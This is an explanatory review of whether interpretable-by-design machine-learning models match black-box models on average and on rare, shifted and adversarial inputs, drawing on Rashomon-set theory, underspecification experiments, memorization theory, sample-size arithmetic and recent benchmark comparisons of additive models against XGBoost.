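# Do interpretable-by-design models match black boxes on rare, shifted and adversarial inputs?

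## What do "interpretable by design", "parity" and "the tails" mean?

Machine learning fits a mathematical function, called a model, to examples so that the model can predict something about new cases, such as whether a patient has melanoma or which word comes next in a sentence. Many of the most accurate models are called black boxes because they are so large that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. The usual example is a standard deep neural network, which passes an input through many layers of simple units. Another is a large tree ensemble, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

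A model is interpretable by design if its developers restrict its structure from the start so that its own computation explains its predictions. The literature also calls such models "inherently interpretable" or "glass box". The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a black box's behaviour afterwards. Advocates of interpretable-by-design models hold that the restriction often reduces accuracy little or not at all. Most of their evidence is average accuracy on benchmark datasets, which barely reflects performance on the rare, shifted or deliberately altered inputs where failure may matter most.

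### A model that is its own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. A secret model may be simple. From its documentation, Rudin concludes that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, would count as interpretable if the company published it. Claims about accuracy and opacity concern the complicated kind.

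A post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can closely match the first model's predictions and still misdescribe how that model reached them. Rudin's example is a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which would be a false account of how the black box works. Other post-hoc tools don't build a second model. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how predictions change as one feature varies. Sankaran (2024) points out in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that the plot needs only inputs paired with outputs. It therefore works on any model, but it cannot show how the model gets from input to output.

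What counts as readable depends on the domain and the reader, and Rudin denies that a single definition could exist. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) takes finer terms from earlier work. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work out its output by hand. It is decomposable if each part makes sense on its own, even when there are too many parts to hold in mind. It is algorithmically transparent if its procedure is fully open though no compact formula exists, as with nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar stored cases.

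Models for images and text rarely meet any of these standards from end to end. Usually only one stage is readable, and it takes its input from an ordinary neural network, so the label "interpretable by design" can refer to anything from the whole model to its last few operations.

### The model families and what stays opaque in each

Sparse linear models add up a handful of features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Rudin reproduces a scoring system, found by the RiskSLIM algorithm, that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the remaining points come from prior arrests. With no prior arrests, someone released at 45 scores −1, which the system converts to a risk of 11.9%, and someone released at 20 scores 1, which it converts to 50.0%.

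Decision trees and rule lists replace the sum with a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A complete rule list from the algorithm CORELS predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Nothing in these models stays opaque as long as they are small, but a linear model with hundreds of weights or a very deep tree is readable only in principle. CORELS deals with this by counting size as a cost. It minimises

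(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

so with λ = 0.01 a further rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

Additive models keep the sum but let each feature contribute through a curve:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here β₀ is a constant, the intercept, and each f_j is a curve that depends on feature x_j alone. Some versions add a few terms that depend on two features at once. For classification, a fixed function then turns the sum into a probability. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models for survival analysis, calls a model a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. The best-known modern additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as open-source software in *InterpretML*. Its training procedure cycles through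 the features repeatedly, adjusting one curve at a time in tiny steps. Afterwards each curve works as a lookup table. In one of their examples, the curve for age climbs steeply between 20 and 50, and a reader can see what a person's age added to the total. The fitted function has no hidden part, although a reader may find it hard to keep many curves and interaction plots in mind at once.

Symbolic regression searches the space of mathematical expressions for a short one that fits the data. Given the times and distances of a falling stone, it might return d = 4.9t². The formula is the entire model, so a reader can understand all of it unless the expression is long.

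An image is a grid of pixels, and even a readable formula over single pixels would mean little. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) therefore works in two steps, predicting named concepts c from the input x and then the label y from the concepts. In the skin-lesion example of *Measuring What Matters* (2026), detectors estimate whether an image shows features such as streaks, and a front-end model predicts melanoma from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the full model as f(g(x)), where the encoder g produces the concepts and f maps them to the label. Because the label depends on the input only through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and have the model recompute the label, which is called a concept intervention.

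The opaque part of a CBM is the encoder, an ordinary deep network. The second step, f, is not always transparent either. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for bird species but a small three-layer network for knee X-rays. They could fit f to the true concepts, fit it to the encoder's predicted concepts, or train both steps jointly. Joint training lets the encoder adjust its concept predictions to help predict the label. Information that the concept names do not cover can then reach the label through the concept layer, which researchers call leakage.

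A prototype network classifies an image by its resemblance to stored pieces of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first one, ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet turns a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers, and compares them with ten prototypes per species. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so closer patches score higher. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network predicts the species from a weighted sum of such scores. A person can read the prototypes, scores and weights, but the convolutional network that produces the lists of numbers, and therefore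 determines what counts as similar, is still opaque.

B-cos networks try to make every layer contribute to the explanation. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and its output depends partly on the cosine of the angle between the two. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weights at one and raise the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so B = 2 cuts the output from half its maximum to a quarter. Training then favours weights that line up with patterns in the input. For any given image each layer acts as a linear map, and the layers collapse into a single one:

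output = W(x)x

The row of W(x) for a class can be drawn as a picture. Ordinary ReLU networks collapse in much the same way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that their weights do not in general line up with the input, so the picture does not have the same meaning. The summary W(x) is exact for only one image, because the map changes from image to image, and nobody has a short description of how it changes.

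Language models have only recently joined the list. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with a concept layer just before its output. The layer rewrites the model's internal state as a sum, so the score of each candidate word splits exactly:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

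Part of the score for "olive" might come from a concept labelled "Mediterranean cuisine". The unknown concepts are learned directions without a human label, and the residual is whatever the concepts miss. Everything before the layer is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, and stays opaque. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

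Weight-sparse transformers are made easier to read by forcing most of their weights to zero, rather than by adding a separate readable layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trains small models this way on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The paper then cuts a model down to the parts needed for a chosen task. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the type forward to where the string ends. A person can read this whole circuit, but the rest of the network goes unread until somebody picks another task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead tries to explain the nonzero weights one by one.

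### Parity

Parity means performing within a stated margin of a black box on a stated set of inputs. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, treats two classifiers as practically equivalent when their mean accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses the same margin but notes that no margin is uniquely correct and that analysts set it from experience. A one-point difference in accuracy means 100 more misclassified patients in every 10,000, which may be negligible for one use and unacceptable for another.

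A test can fail to find a difference without showing parity, because it may have too few cases to reveal a gap. It is better to estimate the probability, given the data, that the true difference lies within the margin. A readable model's score, however high, is evidence about parity only if a black box has been run on the same inputs.

### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

The tail is the inputs that have little effect on average accuracy. Rare cases are the simplest example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else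 right would score 98.8%.

Worst-group accuracy exposes such a model. The analyst divides the data into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, and reports the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, which in this case is zero. Recent work such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses it as the main measure and reports average accuracy beside it. However, someone has to name the groups in advance, and small groups give noisy figures. In a test group of 56 images, a single error changes accuracy by 1.8 points, which is more than the one-point margin.

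Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. When a hospital buys new X-ray equipment, the images look different from the old ones, and a diagnostic model's accuracy may drop even though the diseases are the same. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, and label shift is a change in how common each label is. Some shifts only change the proportions of groups already in the training data, as when a bird classifier is used in a region where waterbirds often stand on land. In that case, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same. This limit doesn't apply to the new X-ray equipment, because its images may belong to none of the old groups.

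An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model err. One of Gao and colleagues' models decides how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Lengthening the list dilutes the average, so the model closes it with the wrong number of brackets. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. This figure means little without the limit and the method of attack, because a weak attack makes any model look robust.

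### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a model's explanations are true matters as much as its accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). They suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that a judge mistakes for the real basis of a risk score. People's ratings of explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because they measure plausibility.

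Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They may erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different verdicts. Madsen and colleagues put one version into a formula. Let Δ be the change in a model's output score when someone edits a concept or removes a word, and Δ̂ the change that the explanation predicts beforehand. The explanation agrees with the model if

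|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for a chosen tolerance ξ. They also require that training has prepared the model for the edited state, since otherwise the test measures its response to something alien.

An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. If a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, the arithmetic correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the concept down, but the label describes only part of what changed. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which is whether the numbers correctly predict the effect of a change, from semantic faithfulness, which is whether the labels accurately describe what the concepts encode. An additive model over plainly measured features such as age has few problems with either. In concept bottlenecks and concept layers, the sum can be exact even when it is uncertain whether the labels are accurate.

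Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and can vary across the input space. For example, a concept detector that tracks bone spurs on familiar X-rays may track something else on images from a new machine, even though its output is still labeled "bone spurs".

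## Can two models tie on average and still differ on rare cases?

Accuracy, like faithfulness, can vary across the input space, and an average doesn't show how much. Yet the best-known argument that interpretable models need not lose accuracy is about averages. Rudin bases this argument partly on experience and partly on mathematics.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that making a model interpretable must reduce its accuracy, but limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of prior arrests. Rudin argues that on such data, after preprocessing, logistic regression and decision lists often do about as well as boosted trees, random forests and deep networks. For images and sound, Rudin grants that deep learning has large advantages, and claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability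 into the networks without losing accuracy.

Much of the evidence comes from Rudin's own projects. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Its most accurate predictors were sparse. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short CORELS rule list and the proprietary COMPAS score had similar rates of true and false positives. Rudin adds that reviewers often reject papers reporting small gains, so researchers have a reason to omit strong simple baselines or tune them badly, which makes black boxes look better than they are.

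These are reasonable grounds for trying a simple model first. But every one of the comparisons scores a dataset as a whole.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's mathematical argument starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

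R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here F is a class of models, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest average loss, and θ is a tolerance. If the loss is the share of cases misclassified and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F whose training error is within one percentage point of f̂'s.

If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The paper measures the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the whole class that belongs to the set. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, and the simple models are scattered through the class at random, then 526 simple models are enough to guarantee with 99% probability that the best of them performs close to the best of the entire class. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 simple models.

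Real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption. It requires that the loss change smoothly as a model changes, and that every good complex model have a simple one close to it. Under those conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. They acknowledge that analysts can rarely verify most of the paper's conditions, and that some depend on the loss over the whole population, which nobody can observe. They suggest an indirect check, which is to train several very different algorithms and compare their scores. If all the scores are about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model in it.

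*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why ties are so common in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, and noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how practitioners train models. The paper also gives reasons to expect good models to disagree more as label noise increases. So the noise that makes an accurate simple model likely to exist also makes it more likely to differ from a black box on individual cases.

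### What equal averages allow

A model belongs to the Rashomon set because of one number, its average loss. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the data. The average accuracy gap between two models is then

average gap = p × (gap in the group) + (1 − p) × (gap elsewhere)

If two models are equally accurate outside a rare group, their accuracy gap within it is the average gap divided by the group's share of the data. An average gap of 0.5 percentage points could therefore mean a gap of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 points in a group that is 1% of the data. The black box could be right about 90% of that group and the interpretable model about 40%.

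Two models can have exactly the same average accuracy and still differ widely on rare cases. A 40-point loss in the same group, which makes up 1% of inputs, lowers average accuracy by 0.4 points, and a gain of about 0.4 points on the other 99% cancels it. Tightening the tolerance θ would not rule this out, because the average gap is already zero.

| Group's share of the data | Gap in the group if the average gap is 0.5 points and the models tie elsewhere | Gain elsewhere that cancels a 40-point loss in the group |
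|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 4.4 points |
| 1% | 50 points | 0.40 points |
| 0.1% | no limit below 100 points | 0.04 points |

Two models are commonly treated as equivalent if their average accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. Under that margin, one model could misclassify every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, while the other classifies them all correctly, and the two would still count as equivalent. The model that fails could be either the interpretable one or the black box.

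*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model close to the best before a small covariate shift remains close to the best afterwards, although all models may get worse. But if the shift is large, and the 1% group above grows to half of all cases, the model that had tied falls almost 20 points behind.

### Models that tie on ordinary tests and then diverge

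In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether the differences that the calculation allows occur in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. The scores then give no reason to prefer one of these models, even if they behave very differently on other data.

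In their experiment, they train the same model many times and change only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. They confirm that the copies score almost the same on ordinary data, then run three kinds of stress test on them. A stratified test scores subgroups separately. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. A contrastive test edits an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

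Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The size of the spread depended on the type of corruption. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

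Copies with similar accuracy also made different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured the correlation between each version's choices and the actual share of women in each profession, which should not matter in sentences that already make the answer clear. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports something similar for agents that act in steps. Five policies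 behaved identically when the agent had five jobs to complete, but had different success rates when it had more.

The evidence is weaker for small subgroups. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for one type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but it could easily explain the variation in the other three types tested. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. The result was clearer for ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, which diverged more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

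None of these experiments compares an interpretable model with a black box. But if models with the same architecture can perform equally well on ordinary data and differently on other inputs, a tie on ordinary data between two different kinds of model is weak evidence that they will also tie elsewhere.

### Why rare cases can require memorization

Underspecification gives no reason to expect the readable model in particular to lose. A theorem about memorization does, at least for compact models.

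*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few are common and a great many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such an example may be an outlier of a kind that almost never recurs, or it may be an atypical example from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data and will recur in use. A learner can't tell the two apart from a single example, so if it ignores all one-off examples, it also ignores the useful ones.

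Feldman defines the memorization of an example's recorded label as the probability that a model predicts that label when the example is in its training data, minus the probability that it does so when the example is left out. The model reproduces a memorized label only because it saw that label in training.

In its simplest form the theorem is

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

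τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E averages over the possible frequencies. The quantity τ₁ is the frequency that one should expect of a subpopulation after seeing it exactly once in n draws. Each one-off example that a model fails to fit costs it, on average, that share of future cases.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With two labels, a model that guesses on the one-offs gets half of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.47, or about 4 percentage points of error. The best achievable error is 8.5%.

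Limiting memorization raises error more for smaller groups. Feldman considers a population with two groups of 5,000 subpopulations each, where one group supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. If the learner can memorize only up to one half on the scale defined above, error rises by about 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

Feldman discusses regularization (penalties on complexity), model compression and privacy protection, all of which limit memorization. The same argument plausibly applies to compact, readable models. For instance, if the CORELS penalty is one percentage point per rule and there are 50,000 training cases, a new rule must correct at least 500 of them. A group of 400 people can therefore never get its own rule, even if that rule would classify all of them correctly.

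The argument has several limits. A model needs to memorize only labels that it cannot predict from the rest of the data. If risk rises with age in the same way for everyone, a smooth curve will predict as well for rare patients as for common ones. Failing to memorize also adds negligible error if hardly any subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. And some interpretable models are not compact. A nearest-neighbour method stores every training example, while concept bottleneck models and prototype networks contain deep encoders that can memorize a great deal.

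Feldman's penalty is a loss of average accuracy. If rare cases together make up a large share of the data and a compact model handles them badly, its average accuracy should be lower, unless it gains elsewhere. A tie on average is therefore some evidence that a readable model does not have a large problem of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about a single rare group that makes up 1% of the data or less.

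Experiments support the theory. Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorized examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many cases in which removing one atypical training image hurt predictions on a similar-looking test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites support from both image and language studies but calls it unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

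### Why constraints might help instead

Some of what a flexible model learns is false, or true only of its training data. Rudin cites a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment, not the lungs. A model that could use only clinical findings could not have used this cue, so it would have lost no accuracy when the equipment changed.

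Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They show that a hypothesis that depends on few features will carry over from training data to shifted data if the two overlap sufficiently on the features that the hypothesis uses and on those that the outcome depends on. All other features can change arbitrarily. For example, a model that uses five of a table's 100 columns is unaffected by changes in the other 95, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on them either.

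D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, 15 versions of the network got worse by different amounts, so the network had been relying partly on hospital routine. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data. They conclude that when many models tie, a constraint that picks out the better-behaved ones need not reduce ordinary accuracy, which is the Rashomon argument applied to robustness.

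The disagreement depends on whether the constraint excludes the right patterns. Sparsity alone favours patterns that predict well with few terms, and these can include the spurious cue. In the Waterbirds data, a one-line rule that uses only the background is right about most training images but wrong about every waterbird on land. The theorem by Aaronson and colleagues provides little reassurance here because the rule uses the background, and a test set full of waterbirds on land overlaps very little with the training data when bird and background are considered together.

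Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows the same weakness in linear models. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. To make the model sparser, modellers group strongly correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. The researchers used the records of mostly British participants to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each keeping a different set of variants. The scores were about equally accurate on other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. The scores' accuracy rankings in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.135.

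Rudin sees having this many equally good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. That choice works if the expert knows which patterns will persist. Otherwise, someone has to test the candidates on the rare or shifted cases, which takes more data than one might expect.

### How many rare cases a comparison needs

Suppose that a black box is right about 90% of a rare group and a readable model about 85%. An analyst tests each model on its own random sample from the group, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula gives the number of rare cases for each model:

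n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the group makes up 1% of the population, finding 680 members by random sampling takes about 68,000 draws for each model. A test set of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 members.

It is much more efficient to run both models on the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong then contribute nothing to the difference, and the required number depends on d, the share of rare cases on which exactly one model is right:

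n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

With a five-point gap, d, the share of rare cases that only one model gets wrong, is at least 5%. It equals 5% if the readable model makes all of the black box's errors and a few more. The analyst then needs about 150 rare cases, or 15,000 random draws. If d is 10%, the analyst needs about 310 rare cases. If the two models err independently, d is 22% and the number returns to 680, though the analyst can now test both models on the same cases. Searching specifically for rare cases avoids most of the random draws, but the cases that are easiest to find may not be typical of the group.

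These figures are for detecting a five-point gap. Showing that two models are about equally accurate takes more data. If both models have a true accuracy of 90% on rare cases, an analyst using separate samples needs about 15,400 rare cases per model to show that they differ by less than one point, with the same 5% error rate and 80% chance of success. At 1% prevalence, that means about 1.5 million random draws per model. Even if the analyst tests both models on the same cases and the models disagree on only 5% of them, the test still needs about 4,300 rare cases.

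More test cases also can't settle how two kinds of model compare if the analyst has trained only one of each. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a stress-test result describes a particular trained model, not its architecture. In their pixelation test, the gap between two copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2). Much of a five-point gap between one interpretable model and one black box could therefore come from the choice of seed, and only repeated training runs of both can rule that out.

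## How strong is the evidence for parity on benchmark averages?

The arguments about rare cases assume that interpretable models match black boxes on average, so it matters how often they do. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, claims that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, and that even on the hardest image benchmarks many interpretable networks "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". The evidence supports this for a good share of tabular classification tasks, but it is much weaker for regression and mixed for text and images. Black boxes for tabular data have also improved a great deal since 2021.

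### Additive models against standard machine learning

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned the models extensively using cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. The study took 68,500 training runs, or about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset. This much tuning answers Rudin's complaint about badly tuned baselines.

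They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data, which is a weaker claim than parity. A strict trade-off would mean that interpretable models are always less accurate, so finding some datasets where an additive model wins is enough to refute it. Black boxes could still win on most datasets, and by more than a point.

The gaps are easier to judge in a smaller study by much the same team. In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) ran five additive models and six standard ones on 12 datasets, with default or recommended settings, and describe the scores as very close. The largest gap on classification was 0.012 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The largest gap on regression, where the target is a number, was 0.019 in root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical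 error size.

The regression gap comes from a dataset on bike rentals. The best additive model had a typical error of 0.060, which was 46% larger than the 0.041 of XGBoost, a popular method for building ensembles of boosted trees.

Zschech and colleagues also compared the best additive model on each dataset with the best black box. On airline data, one of the two classification datasets with the largest gap, the best additive model was ExNN. Its plots mix all the features together, and the researchers call them hardly interpretable when there are many features. Anyone who needed a readable model for that dataset would have had to accept a gap at least as large.

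Results like these also vary between papers. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review by Doohan and colleagues, covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, but their advantage narrowed over time. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, highlights the review's finding that between 76% and 97% of the variation in relative performance, depending on the metric, lies between papers. The blog attributes this to the research teams and how they tuned their models, but differences in the papers' data probably contribute too. This variation is a good reason not to rely on any single comparison, including the ones below. Billa and colleagues add that systematic evaluations of readable models on tabular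 data are scarce and often report only aggregate performance.

### Recent additive models against boosted trees

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) proposes an additive model that is easier to read than an EBM. For classification, the model replaces each numerical feature's curve with at most two thresholds, such as "bilirubin of at least 5.94". The paper tests it on six classification datasets, each split at random into training and test data 1,000 times. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

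| Dataset | Logistic regression | FlagGAM | EBM without pairwise terms | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Adult income | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.821 |

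The score rises from left to right in every row, as the models become more flexible. XGBoost always beats the EBM, but only by 0.001 to 0.023. A study with only a few splits could easily have missed this lead, because on the smaller datasets a model's score varies by about 0.02 from one split to the next, which is more than most of the gaps. The result also depends on which black box is used, since the same EBM beat a random forest on four of the six datasets.

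An EBM can do better with pairwise terms. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces an additive model, CALM, and compares it with XGBoost and several kinds of EBM on 24 datasets. On the ten classification datasets, XGBoost and the EBM with pairwise terms both average 85.1% accuracy. XGBoost leads by at least one percentage point on two of these datasets, and the EBM does so on three.

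The EBM has a larger error than the other model on ten of the 14 regression datasets. Across all 14, its RMSE is about 10% higher at the median, and it is 78% higher on a dataset that uses voice recordings to predict the severity of Parkinson's symptoms.

The metric may be part of the explanation. Accuracy improves only when a case moves across the decision threshold, while RMSE reflects every improvement. Noise probably matters too. The classification datasets on which the EBM matches or beats XGBoost include re-arrest and credit risk, which are noisy human outcomes of the kind on which Semenova and colleagues expect many models to tie. The two datasets on which XGBoost leads cover speech sounds and particle showers recorded by a telescope. If that pattern is general, parity depends as much on the data as on the models.

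Neither XGBoost nor the EBM was tuned for these 24 datasets. XGBoost used 300 boosting rounds on every dataset, and on the re-arrest data it scored below even the EBM without pairwise terms. This looks like overfitting, which tuning often fixes, so the tie in classification may slightly overstate the EBM's relative performance.

CALM's developers also count two models as tied unless their averages differ by more than the larger of their standard deviations across the five test folds. On a dataset of 106 appendicitis patients, CALM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 9 points, so it could trail by 8 points and still tie. It averaged 84.1%, compared with 86.8% for an EBM without pairwise terms. The claim that CALM never underperforms such models depends on this rule, so it does not establish parity.

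### What a closer match costs the reader

Closing the gap found on the bike rentals dataset in 2022 requires a model that captures interactions between features. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and days off, and a model with one curve per feature has to average the two patterns. An EBM can capture the difference with a pairwise term, drawn as a surface. CALM instead uses several curves for the same feature, each with conditions for when it applies, such as one curve for working days and one for days off. Its depth setting limits the number of conditions per curve.

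Koike (2026), in *BAM*, instead builds the whole model from a few surfaces, each with a single smooth peak or valley. In the table, the scores for BAM and for the EBM with about 65 surfaces come from Koike, and the rest come from the CALM study. The two studies prepared the data slightly differently, but their scores for a plain EBM are almost identical.

| Model | What there is to read | RMSE (rentals per hour) |
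|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairwise terms | one curve per feature | 100.2 |
| CALM, depth 1 | up to 2 curves per feature | 73.7 |
| BAM | 15 simple surfaces | 66.0 |
| CALM, depth 2 | up to 4 curves per feature | 62.4 |
| EBM with 10 pairwise terms | one curve per feature and 10 surfaces | 54.8 |
| EBM with default pairwise terms | one curve per feature and about 65 surfaces | 49.4 |
| CALM, depth 6 | up to 64 curves per feature | 48.7 |
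| XGBoost | not readable | 39.4 |

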